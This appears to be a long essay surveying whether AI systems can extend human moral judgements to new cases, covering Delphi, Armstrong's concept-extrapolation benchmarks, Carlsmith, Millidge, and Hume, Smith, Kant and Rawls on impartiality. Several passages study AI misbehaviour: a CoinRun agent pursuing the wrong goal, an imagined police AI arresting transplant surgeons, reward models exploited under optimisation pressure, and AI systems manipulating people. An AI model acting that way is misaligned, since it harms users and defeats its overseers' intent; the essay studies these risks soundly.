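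Tsu presents Jackson, Pettit and Smith as defending a rule-based account of moral perception against particularists who appeal to networks. His main objection is that their account can't explain why people find some murders or lies more typical than others, just as they find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. A rule that a case either satisfies or doesn't can't rank cases this way, but distance from a prototype can. However, a network with prototypes still turns descriptions into verdicts in a regular way. Tsu's objection may therefore count against short rules that people could write down without counting against the existence of a pattern.

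The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that networks may explain individual judgement but, as Tsu reports, he argues that people still need moral rules to solve moral problems together. Tsu replies that such rules only summarise judgements, so particularists can accept them.

Churchland's theory implies that a network can judge beyond its examples if training has arranged its internal space well. He emphasised how people acquire moral skills by living among others, and didn't have systems trained mainly on text in mind. A surface feature of the training examples could also distort the network's internal space. If honest answers were always longer in training, the network's prototype of a good answer may be partly a prototype of a long one. If networks find a common pattern, separately trained models should represent values in similar ways, which researchers can check.

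### Millidge on judging and doing

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, applies the optimistic view to trained models. In "Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities" (2024), he argues that a system's understanding of human values should extend further into unfamiliar situations than its ability to act effectively. Soares expects the reverse.

One premise of this view is that judging an outcome is easier than achieving it. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and people can recognise a good outcome long before they know how to bring it about. An agent has to plan for many possible futures, while a judge can consider one outcome at a time. Millidge also observes that reward models are often small additions to a language model, which suggests that evaluation needs relatively little beyond what the language model already has.

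The comparison with proofs is only partly convincing. A mathematician can check each step of a proof against agreed rules, but nobody has such rules for judging the transplant patient's case. Judging a plan may also require predicting its effects, which takes the same skill as planning. A model used as a judge in training must also stay accurate when training favours outputs that it wrongly scores highly. Larger reward models did this better in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so better evaluation took more compute there.

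Millidge's other main premise is that learners acquire values early and from plentiful evidence. Young children know what they want well before they can get it. People write about values constantly, so a language model learns about them while learning to predict text, before developers train it on preferences. Acting effectively over long periods in a complicated world requires abilities that text teaches less directly.

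However, knowing what one wants is different from knowing what is right, which children take years to learn. A large body of text also contains a lot of disagreement and prejudice. Talkie learned its opinion of interracial marriage from such text. A model may accurately learn what many different people value without learning which of them to believe.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* raises a further objection while granting that models will understand human values. It accepts that training favours simple solutions and that this helps a system's intelligence carry over to new situations, but denies that it helps aligned behaviour carry over as much. It holds that the main danger isn't confusion about what supervisors want. Like Soares's argument, this objection concerns what a system pursues, so it leaves much of what Millidge claims about judgement unchallenged.

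### Delphi

Delphi was the first large attempt to find out how far a network could extend people's everyday moral judgements. The Allen Institute for AI released it in 2021, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. The researchers combined four existing datasets into one of 1.7 million judgements, for example that it is rude to judge people by their appearance. They then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on these judgements. The model had already learned to answer common-sense questions.

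Jiang and colleagues took inspiration from John Rawls's 1951 proposal that philosophers could look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. The researchers don't claim that the judgements Delphi learned are correct.

Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8% of the examples held back from its training data. GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, scored 79.5% with no examples in its prompt. That gap probably overstates the difference in moral understanding, because Delphi was trained on judgements from the same sources. The older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when researchers put sample judgements in its prompt, so its lower score may have come largely from lacking examples of how the crowdworkers answered.

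How quickly Delphi learned is more informative. It reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples, at most about 1,700 judgements. A model could not have learned unrelated verdicts so fast, so this is good evidence that the judgements follow a pattern. Delphi's earlier training on text must have supplied much of the head start that Jackson, Pettit and Smith leave unexplained in their argument.

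The researchers also wrote 259 new situations by adding context to simple acts. Delphi rated killing a bear unacceptable, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child unacceptable. Whenever added context made people's judgements more or less favourable, Delphi's moved in the same direction. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match. Training on a mixture of simple acts and acts in context produced 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a set of simple acts seven times as large. A network can evidently learn some of the context-dependence that Dancy emphasised. But the 259 situations mostly combined familiar elements, such as libraries, funerals and phone calls, so they tested new combinations more than new kinds of case.

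Small changes in wording exposed weaknesses in Delphi's judgements. Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable", according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What*. In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children "okay", and only $15 billion "wasteful". Visitors to Delphi's website also elicited racist and sexist answers, and within days the site carried a disclaimer. These examples show what could go wrong but not how often, since people shared the worst answers.

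Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi systematically for one kind of failure by combining 38 statements of human rights with 213 social identities, which gave 8,094 prompts such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. Changing "have" to "should have" reduced the figure to 0.2%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned people's ideals as well as their biases. Alternatively, Delphi may sometimes have treated the first wording as a factual claim. Either way, a model can appear to hold different values depending on whether a prompt is about how the world is or how it ought to be.

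Extra training on carefully chosen questions, many of them about social justice, produced an improved model, Delphi+. Its answers conflicted with 0.7% of the original prompts and 0.1% of the reworded ones. Crowdworkers again supplied the judgements, so the new data filled gaps in the sample but reflected much the same standpoint. Delphi also remained weak on customs outside the United States. For example, it classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

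Delphi made some errors that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues discuss the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs", where a person would immediately see that the harm outweighs the benefit. To handle such cases, they built a hybrid system that breaks an act into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on each part and on paraphrases of the whole. The system then adds ten moral principles, such as a rule against killing, and selects the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. For shooting a bear to save a child, it combines a negative verdict on the shooting with a positive one on the rescue and rates the act acceptable. The researchers took the ten principles from a moral theory they had selected, not from the judgements Delphi had learned.

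## The view that new cases need reflection as well as a learned pattern

Delphi's hybrid system weighed learned verdicts against ten moral principles, but it could not revise the principles. On the view that new cases also need reflection, an unfamiliar case may require changing the verdicts, the principles or both. A learned pattern records how people have applied a concept so far. When features that used to occur together appear separately, the pattern supports more than one answer, and someone has to decide how to extend the concept. Defenders of this view think the decision takes reasoning, which more examples of the old kind cannot replace.

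### When concepts splinter

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has worked on this problem for several years, partly at the company Aligned AI. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a paper from his group, also uses death as an example. It describes an imaginary police AI that still defines death as a stopped heart, even though the usual signs of death no longer always occur together. The AI arrests heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths, although their patients recover.

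Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, calls what happened to the definition "model splintering". The model here is a picture of how the world works, and it splinters when circumstances change so much that its concepts break down. Value splintering is the same breakdown in a value or goal, such as preventing deaths. The remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

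In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong outlined a mathematical version. A model consists of a set of features and a probability distribution over their values. For a doctor in 1930, the features might include whether a patient's heart is beating and whether the brain has stopped for good, and the distribution would make it very unlikely that both were true for long. A doctor with a ventilator needs a different distribution. To compare the two models, one translates each model's features into the other's and checks whether the probabilities match. If they match, the new model only adds detail; otherwise, the old model contained mistakes, and a goal stated in its terms may no longer have a clear meaning. The comparison can show that a concept has splintered, but not how to extend it. Armstrong said the formalism might be useful only as an aid to thinking.

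Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, says that the ability to extend values to new situations is vital to AI alignment. He distinguishes three ways a system might do this. In naive generalisation, it applies its existing categories unchanged, as the police AI does. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it. They might add an exception for transplant surgeons, but the next unforeseen case would need another. In explicit generalisation, the system can extend concepts much as people do, so human oversight helps but the system doesn't depend on it.

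A system capable of explicit generalisation would notice that a case doesn't fit the usual concepts, find the concepts that do apply, and weigh them to reach a verdict. Armstrong thinks current language models are good at the weighing but poor at the earlier steps. He gave Claude Fable 5 a puzzle about a scientist who defines humans as upright creatures without natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and denies that this small, pale and a bit stupid creature is a real human. The model sided with those who called the creature human. It mentioned that Diogenes mocked Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by producing a plucked chicken, but it didn't consider that this "fellow" might also be a chicken.

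Armstrong admits that the puzzle was misleading, and one answer from one model is weak evidence. He was also seeking funding for research on the steps he considers missing. Still, the example illustrates how a judgement can go wrong before any considerations are weighed, because the description has already suggested which concepts matter.

### Asking which concept was meant

Armstrong's group built an image benchmark called HappyFaces to test a simple form of concept extrapolation. In the labelled training pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has the word "SAD". The labels therefore fit two concepts, the expression and the caption.

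| Picture | Among the labelled pictures? | Label by expression | Label by caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | Yes | Happy | Happy |
| Unsmiling, "SAD" | Yes | Sad | Sad |
| Smiling, "SAD" | No | Happy | Sad |
| Unsmiling, "HAPPY" | No | Sad | Happy |

An ordinary classifier learns only one rule, usually the easier one. It then labels an unsmiling face with the caption "HAPPY" without indicating that the case is ambiguous. Either label could be right, since the developers may have wanted a system that reads faces or one that reads text. Armstrong proposes that the classifier produce both rules, show a person the mismatched picture and ask for its label. If the person answers "sad", the classifier uses the expression rule for all later pictures. The same approach would separate the honesty rule from the length rule, given one honest answer that is shorter than the dishonest one.

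Finding the two rules is harder than choosing between them. Armstrong gives the example of pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could rely on any curve or corner. New pictures narrow down the possibilities even if nobody labels them. If some show a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits are the features that no longer match, and the classifier should form a rule for each.

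HappyFaces therefore measures how many mismatched pictures a method needs. A method that applied only the caption rule to both tasks would average 75%, because it would get every caption right and half the expressions. DivDis, an earlier method from another group, worked best when about half of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched. Armstrong's group reported 92.5% when only 10% were mismatched.

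Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea to an agent playing a simple platform game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers tested agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. A program that only moved right got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and an agent with ordinary training got it in 59.1%. That agent sometimes passed the coin and jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

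The new agent explored 50 of the changed levels without learning whether it had succeeded, and formed two candidate goals, one matching the coin and the other the right-hand end of the level. A person could then look at one picture for each goal and choose the coin. After further practice towards that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. A version that pursued the average of the two goals, without a person's choice, got it in 65.4%.

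The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right goal, because the new agent also practised on the changed levels and the standard agent did not. That practice was short, though, at 100,000 steps compared with the standard agent's 200 million steps of training. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check. Both tests involve concepts much simpler than moral ones.

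Armstrong says that asking a person is a stopgap for current systems. He thinks the greater challenge is making sure the candidates include the right extension. A person can single out one of 1,024 candidates by answering ten yes-or-no questions, but cannot select an extension that the system never produced.

Cases like the transplant patient raise a further difficulty. The people who labelled the faces knew whether they meant expressions or captions, but the writers talkie learned from had never settled which sign of death mattered most. People today can answer that question for them only by working out what the answer should be.

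### Reflective equilibrium

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith argues that philosophy is how people extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which develops Claude, but writes in a personal capacity. He compares people's existing verdicts to training data, because they show how a concept applies to a limited range of cases. Philosophers propose a general account that fits those verdicts, try it on stranger cases, and revise the account or the verdicts when they conflict. They hope to reach a state in which principles and verdicts fit together, which Rawls named reflective equilibrium. Goodman had earlier described a similar process for rules of inference in the book that introduced "grue".

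Suppose someone starts from the principle that a person is dead once their own heart has stopped for good. A woman who has received a heart transplant meets that condition, but she is sitting up and talking. Hardly anyone would deny that she is alive, so the principle has to change. Someone could instead hold that a person is dead once their blood has stopped circulating for good, or once their brain has stopped for good. The woman is alive under both versions, but they differ on whether the man whose heart the surgeons want to take is dead.

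Someone who is sure that a warm body with a beating heart is not a corpse has a reason to choose the circulation rule, while someone who thinks a person is no longer alive once thought and feeling are impossible has a reason to choose the brain rule. A further case may make either of them reconsider. Carlsmith notes that intuitions carry substantial but limited weight, that a principle's simplicity also counts, and that philosophers may end up endorsing different equilibria.

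Reflection can also overturn verdicts about familiar cases, as in Carlsmith's example of someone who used to think eating meat was acceptable and decides that it is wrong. A learner that only continues a pattern has no reason to reject a verdict that fits the pattern, but someone who reflects may find that the verdict conflicts with a principle they are unwilling to give up. The third view can therefore explain how a model could come to judge somewhat independently of its sources. But consistency alone would not guarantee this independence, since a writer in 1930 who disapproved of interracial marriage could have adjusted his other principles to fit.

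### Knowing how to reflect and doing it

Carlsmith says AI systems need to be good at the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection (capability) and to actually do it (disposition). He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability, since a system that surpasses people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at this one. Developers may still want it sooner than it would arrive by default. He worries more about disposition, because a system could know exactly how people would extend a concept and still extend it differently.

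Soares makes a similar distinction between understanding what people want and pursuing it, but he is concerned mainly with conduct, while Carlsmith's version also applies to judgement. A model judge that could explain every consideration about the transplant patient might still decide by a cruder rule, such as approving whatever a hospital permits. A test of how well a model discusses moral questions would reveal this only if it also checked whether the discussion affected the model's verdicts.

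A model that is unsure could often ask people. Carlsmith's main example of when it may not be able to is manipulation. People regard brainwashing as manipulative, but they have no settled view of how much emotional rhetoric is acceptable. An AI system that can predict people's reactions far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser will face choices that existing customs don't cover. Some of these choices may be too complicated to explain, and others may leave no time to ask.

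Asking the user may also be manipulative. Suppose a system can tell that a user will approve of a persuasive message if it is called "encouragement" and object if it is called "pressure". The system's choice of word will largely determine the answer. Even a neutral-sounding description would require the system to judge which facts the user needs. Consent obtained in this way can't establish that the system has respected the user's autonomy, so the system needs a sound understanding of manipulation before it asks. Carlsmith thinks that AI systematically manipulating humanity could be an existential catastrophe.

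Carlsmith also argues that AI safety requires only a limited amount of philosophy, because developers don't need a system whose values would remain sound under unlimited self-improvement and power. A concept such as honesty has to withstand only the pressure that a particular system puts on it, and it is more likely to do so if the system uses honesty to restrain its behaviour than if it tries to be as honest as possible. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that mild selection improved answers while strong selection made them worse. Carlsmith adds that recognising the most dangerous forms of misconduct, such as killing everyone or lying about one's motives, doesn't take sophisticated philosophy.

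Carlsmith also suggests that the features that make a case borderline may make it matter less. Someone who values life, for example, need not care much whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive. This seems right for the pattern but not for the case of the transplant patient, where an equally unclear boundary separates saving one person from killing another. He argues more broadly that people constantly make philosophical mistakes, including serious ones, and can usually correct them later.

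His essay contains no experiments. He recommends training models on expert examples of people extending a concept in practice, and studying how models' views change when they have a chance to reflect. Developers already train some models on written principles, but following a principle is different from knowing when to revise it.

### Whether there is a correct extension

A concept may have one natural successor, several or none. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says the concept of energy survived the move to relativity in a recognisable form. "Temperature" has at least two successors, one in physics and another in the study of how heat and cold feel. The ancient Greek concepts of fire and air as elements have no real successor in modern science.

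Armstrong doubts that human values have a "true essence" to be discovered. He counts the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success, even though it contradicted the original authors' intent. But he thinks people who rebuilt the idea of legal equality from their basic feelings about fairness might arrive at something quite different. He also accepts that judging whether an extension has gone well depends on values that themselves need extending. Most readers today would call women's suffrage a success, but they would be judging by standards that it helped to create.

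Even if no single extension is correct, some can still be clearly bad. Armstrong's interviewer, Daniel Filan, gives the example of a rule like Goodman's grue, in which a person wants a high bank balance until a public digital record reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. Armstrong would dismiss this rule because nothing in people's behaviour suggests such a reversal, their other values don't reverse this way, and they would reject the rule if asked. These reasons rely on knowledge of human values, so they can exclude contrived rules that fit the training labels. Like entrenchment, they don't settle the choice between the heart rule and the brain rule.

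Armstrong's suggestion for a system that can't choose is to combine the remaining candidates cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose a system has 100 units of some resource to divide between two candidate values and gives *x* units to the first. It would choose *x* to maximise:

ln(*x*) + ln(100 − *x*)

The sum is greatest at *x* = 50 and falls without limit as either share approaches zero, so the system would always give each value some share. This makes sense when the values compete for resources, as art and medicine do. Armstrong concedes that it works badly when an action is good by one value and wrong by the other. Surgeons can't take half of the patient's heart, and leaving it in place follows one rule but breaks the other.

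Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend moral concepts, so he calls the philosophy he wants from AI "human-like" rather than "correct". His example is whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. Different ways of refining the same moral practice could lead to different answers, and people may care about using their own way even if they can't describe it. Teaching a model to extend values would then be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics. People might also reflect in different ways, so developers would have to decide whose way the model should learn. A traditional alternative is to ask what an ideally informed and impartial observer would approve of.

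People's current verdicts are not the final standard under either possibility. If there is a correct way to extend people's values to new cases, everyone could be wrong about it. If the standard is what people would endorse on reflection, they can still be wrong about what that is. In both cases a model could in principle judge better than the people it learned from, but in the second it could not be right if people would disagree with it after full reflection.

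Checking any such improvement is difficult. Carlsmith points out that researchers can test forecasting methods on short-term predictions, but they have no comparable way to find out whether a moral verdict was right. They can observe which views people come to share, but a consensus may be mistaken. Armstrong makes a related contrast with science, where a system can discard any concept that doesn't help it predict the world, whereas it can't discard the concept of a human being from its values on those grounds.

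Moral judgements do get some feedback, because many rest partly on factual claims. For example, evidence about actual marriages could refute talkie's reason for objecting to interracial ones. Researchers can also check whether a model treats similar cases alike. However, neither check would settle a disagreement between two people who agree on the facts about the transplant patient but consistently apply different principles.

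### Extending evolution's distortions

Reflection starts from values that people already have, and evolution shaped some of them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine how this affects attempts to give AI systems suitable values. Evolutionary debunkers try to undermine a value by explaining how it evolved. Suppose someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they believe this only because of a pill designed to produce the belief. The belief could still be true, but they no longer have good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection resembles the pill, because it favoured attitudes that helped people's ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were morally correct.

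A model that extended human values consistently could extend their distortions too. If evolution made people favour their own group, for example, a model might learn to give little weight to the interests of animals or digital minds. Reflection might not remove this bias, because it works by reconciling verdicts and principles, many of which could share the bias.

Some debunking arguments target all moral values. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that if moral truths existed independently of anyone's attitudes, evolved values would be extremely unlikely to match them. One reply is that an argument which would overturn most of a person's beliefs is less credible than the beliefs themselves. This reply is reasonable against the broadest arguments, but it does little to defend a single suspect value, such as favouring one's own group, which people could give up while keeping the rest.

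Another reply is to correct the suspect values and extend what remains. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for instance, have argued that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence. This reply can't answer an argument that undermines all values, because nothing would remain to extend. It is also easy to overcorrect. Dale and Saad warn that a system trained to discount tribal attitudes might also discard warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

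Street's own answer is constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's actual attitudes. If so, there is no independent moral truth for evolution to have led people away from. Dale and Saad reply that evolution may have distorted people's judgements about constructivism itself, and that particular values could still fail by its standard. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief if they had full information, including facts about evolution. On a constructivist view, those evolutionary facts are evidence against the belief.

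Carlsmith's human-like philosophy has a similar advantage, because if the standard is what people would endorse on reflection, the evolutionary origin of their values doesn't automatically discredit them. But people who reflect well would take that origin into account, so a model reflecting on their behalf would have to as well. The debunking arguments are therefore most persuasive as a reason to examine particular values, and the third view allows for such examination. They are a stronger objection to merely continuing a learned pattern, which gives a value the same weight regardless of its origin.

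The same reasoning could undermine a model's confidence in its own values, since these also have a causal history. Dale and Saad suggest that a system sensitive to debunking arguments might question any attempt to align it with human values. The reasoning also limits how much a model's agreement counts as evidence. Talkie would probably have disapproved of interracial marriage whether or not such marriages did any harm, because its sources disapproved, so its verdict adds almost nothing to theirs.

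Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little in response to such arguments, while allowing people to correct them. A mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, whereas people can remedy a missed improvement later. Dale and Saad propose a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. If three members each had an independent 10% chance of accepting a bad argument, all three would accept it 0.1% of the time. If they shared the same weakness, all three could accept it up to 10% of the time. Shared weaknesses are a serious concern for the suggested trial with three differently fine-tuned copies of GPT-4, because the copies would have learned from the same text.

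Dale and Saad acknowledge that the preference for inaction is less suitable for settings such as motorway driving, where doing nothing can be dangerous. It also protects a model's prejudices along with its sound values. A model trained in 1930 that was reluctant to revise its values would have kept its opposition to interracial marriage until someone corrected it, and many of the people who could have corrected it would have shared that opposition.

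## Accounts of impartial judgement and the case for applying them to models

A model can correct a prejudice in its training data only if it has a standard other than the opinions in that data. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have looked for such a standard in the verdicts of an impartial judge. They have described that judge in several ways, and a few recent writers think a language model could fit some of these descriptions better than any person can.

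### Correcting for one's own position

David Hume held that moral judgement begins in sympathy, by which one person's feelings pass to another. People approve of a character that benefits others because they share the pleasure it brings. They feel more sympathy for neighbours than for strangers, yet the English admire the same qualities in China as at home. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume explained this by comparing moral judgement to eyesight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful.

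People make the same correction when they judge character. A man may feel more warmly towards his hard-working servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom Hume considered a great patriot. He doesn't call the servant more admirable, because he knows that Brutus would have impressed him more if he had known him equally well. He has adopted what Hume calls a general point of view, in which he ignores his own interests and considers how someone's character affects that person and the people who deal with them. Hume gives a practical reason for judging this way. If everyone judged from their own position, they would constantly contradict one another, and would contradict themselves whenever their circumstances changed.

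Talkie's judgement of interracial marriage already has roughly this form, since it is based on harmony between the spouses and not on anyone else's convenience. But it rests on a false belief about such marriages, and taking a general point of view would not correct that belief.

Hume admits that people often can't correct their feelings and so correct only their language. A language model could presumably learn the corrected language without having feelings. In Hume's theory, though, the words still stand for what someone would feel at close range, so the model would depend on the sympathy of the people who wrote its training text.

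In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Hume's friend Adam Smith applied a similar method to a person's own conduct. He wrote that someone who examines their own behaviour divides into two people, one who acted and one who judges. The judge imagines how a fair and impartial spectator would see the act, and approves if that spectator could share the motives behind it. Smith thought people learn to do this from other people's reactions, and that a man who grew up alone would know no more about the merits of his character than about the beauty of his face, because he would have no mirror for either.

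Smith distinguishes receiving praise from deserving it, which suggests that the spectator is more than a product of training. A sensible person takes little satisfaction in mistaken praise, and a good act deserves approval even if nobody learns of it. The spectator judges as other people would if they were better informed. Training on human ratings rewards a model for receiving praise, even when annotators have overlooked an error. The model could learn the difference between receiving praise and deserving it only from another source, such as the many texts in which people describe having been deceived.

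Smith believed that only this inner judge lets people see their own interests in proportion to those of others. He also warned that selfish passions can corrupt its judgement. A model without selfish passions would avoid that danger, but it could still learn selfishness from the people whose approval it was trained on.

In *Critique of the Aesthetic Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant holds that a judgement of beauty must be free of personal interest, and that even the least such interest makes it partial. For example, someone asked whether a palace is beautiful might reply that its owner wasted the labour of the poor on it, which may be true but doesn't answer the question. Kant adds that people who enjoy the smell of a flower speak only for themselves, while people who call the flower beautiful claim everyone's agreement. As *Cosmopolitan Sensus Communis* explains, they are claiming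 that everyone ought to agree, not predicting that everyone will. Judging in this way requires what Kant calls an enlarged way of thinking, in which people compare their judgement with those that others might make and set aside the limitations of their own position.

Kant saw a deep similarity between aesthetic and moral judgement, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*. But he based morality on principles that a person could will as universal laws, not on comparing viewpoints. In the 1960s, Hannah Arendt applied enlarged thinking to politics, where people often have to decide without a rule that fits. For her, the judge imagines standing in other people's places but still reaches an independent conclusion, which can be valid only among the people whose places the judge has considered. By that standard, a model's verdicts could be valid only among the people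 whose situations it has learned to represent.

### Who is qualified to judge

A judge who sets personal interests aside may still be ignorant or insensitive. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume lists five qualities that a critic of the arts needs: good sense, delicacy of perception, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He calls critics who have all five "true judges" and takes their joint verdict as the standard of beauty.

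Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from the same barrel. One says it is good except for a hint of leather, the other except for a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. No such discovery could prove a verdict on the transplant patient right. But Hume also suggests answering a bad critic by showing that a principle the critic accepts in other cases applies to this one too. This resembles the reflection Carlsmith recommends, and a model could take part in it.

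Language models have processed more works than any critic could read, so they may have an advantage in practice and comparison. Freedom from prejudice is a harder condition to meet. Hume asks critics to forget their friendships and rivalries, and to take up the position of the audience for whom a work was made. He fell short of this himself when, in the same essay, he dismissed the Quran as a "wild and absurd performance" and assumed that the crudest painting would delight "a peasant or Indian". Knowing what impartiality requires evidently doesn't make someone impartial, so a model that can explain Hume's conditions might also fail to meet them.

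Hume also points out that people may agree on moral words while disagreeing about what they cover. Everyone who speaks of justice or virtue approves of it, because approval is part of what the words mean. But the heroes Homer praises are more ferocious and deceitful than a later poet would have allowed. Similarly, a model's endorsement of fairness is poor evidence of how it would decide a particular case.

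Hume accepts that equally good critics can disagree without any of them being at fault. For example, a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume is less tolerant about morals, and considers a poem worse if it depicts vicious conduct without condemning it, even if the poet was following the customs of the time.

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth built an imagined judge into the meaning of moral statements. On his theory, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, perhaps with approval. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list six traits of this observer:

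| Trait | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every fact that isn't itself ethical |
| Omnipercipient | Can imagine and use all those facts at once |
| Disinterested | Gives no person or thing priority merely because of which one it is |
| Dispassionate | Is unaffected by emotions |
| Consistent | Gives the same verdict when the case is the same |
| Normal | Is otherwise like an average person |

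Firth gave the observer every non-ethical fact because choosing the relevant ones would already require a moral standard. Knowing these facts would rule out talkie's reason for objecting to interracial marriage, but it would not settle the transplant patient's case. The last trait gives the observer ordinary human reactions, but ordinary people differ in how they react to a warm body with a beating heart. Two observers with all six traits might therefore reach opposite verdicts.

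That would be a serious problem for Firth, who wanted moral statements to hold regardless of who makes them. Richard Brandt thought a relativist version of the theory could keep most of its other features. Critics also complained that no human could be an ideal observer. No language model could be one either, since every model lacks some facts and none is a normal person in other respects, but a model might come closer than a human to having some of the traits.

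### Impartial rules that disagree

Even judges who ignore their own interests need a rule for weighing other people's. John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing without knowing who they would turn out to be, but arrived at different rules.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described people who choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or idea of a good life, so they can't choose principles that favour themselves. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. In Harsanyi's version, from the 1950s, the chooser has an equal chance of becoming each person and picks whatever gives the highest expected welfare. Neuman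 (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that this leads to utilitarianism rather than Rawls's principles.

Suppose ten people face a choice between two policies, and numbers can represent their welfare. Policy A gives nine people 10 and one person 1. Policy B gives all ten people 6. Under policy A, Harsanyi's chooser has a 90% chance of getting 10 and a 10% chance of getting 1, so the expected welfare is:

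0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1

Harsanyi's chooser prefers policy A because its expected value is higher than the certain 6 under policy B. Someone who gives priority to the worst off chooses B, because the worst-off person gets 1 under A and 6 under B.

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 9.1 | 6 | A |
| Best outcome for the worst off | 1 | 6 | B |
| Lowest total | 91 | 60 | B |

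All three rules are impartial, because none of these figures would change if any two people swapped places. A judge who followed the last one would be trying to make people as badly off as possible, yet would pick the same policy here as a judge who protects the worst off. A single verdict is therefore not enough to identify the rule a judge followed, and an impartial rule isn't necessarily a good one.

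A judge could also combine the two measures, giving the worst-off person's welfare a weight of *w* and the average a weight of 1 − *w*. Policy A then scores *w* + 9.1(1 − *w*) and policy B always scores 6, so B scores higher once *w* exceeds about 0.38. Impartiality gives no reason to prefer a weight of 0.5, which favours B, to one of 0.3, which favours A.

The result also depends on what the numbers measure. If they are incomes, each extra unit may add less to a person's welfare than the one before. For example, let the welfare from an income of *x* be −1/*x*. Policy A's expected welfare is then 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.19. Policy B's is −1/6, or about −0.17, so Harsanyi's chooser now prefers B.

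Rawls also disagreed with Harsanyi more deeply, denying that people behind the veil would have reason to treat every position as equally likely, and that gains for many people could make up for a severe loss to a few. He also intended his principles for a society's basic institutions, so applying them to a single policy simplifies his view.

A veil of ignorance is less helpful when it is unclear who counts as a person. Someone behind the veil could ask whether surgeons should take a patient's heart for transplant, knowing she might be either the patient or the woman waiting for the heart. But if the patient is already dead, she could not turn out to be him. She therefore has to decide whether he is alive before she can use the veil to consider his interests.

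### Insiders and outsiders

The outcome of an impartial procedure also depends on who takes part. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls impartiality "closed" if the procedure uses only judgements from the group concerned, and "open" if it also uses those of outsiders. Rawls's procedure is closed because the people behind the veil belong to one society, while Smith's is open because the spectator may view a society's customs from a distance. In *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023), Tomczak likewise takes Smith to imply that people should learn from views far outside their own communities.

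Closed impartiality can remove favouritism within a group, but not beliefs that the whole group shares. Smith's example was infanticide, which even educated Athenians accepted. An Athenian who forgot his own rank and wealth would still have accepted it. Defenders of Rawls can reply that people may listen to outsiders when they decide whether to accept the principles chosen behind the veil, but the veil doesn't supply the outsiders' arguments.

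Averaging many viewpoints has the same weakness. Suppose four groups have equally good claims to a water supply, but only three have left any writing. Writers from each of the three score their own group's claim at 10 and every other claim at 4. If a model averages the scores, each of these groups gets (10 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 6, so favouritism cancels out among the three, but the group that left no writing gets 4. More text from the same writers would not change this. If the fourth group's writers were included and scored the same way, all four groups would get 5.5.

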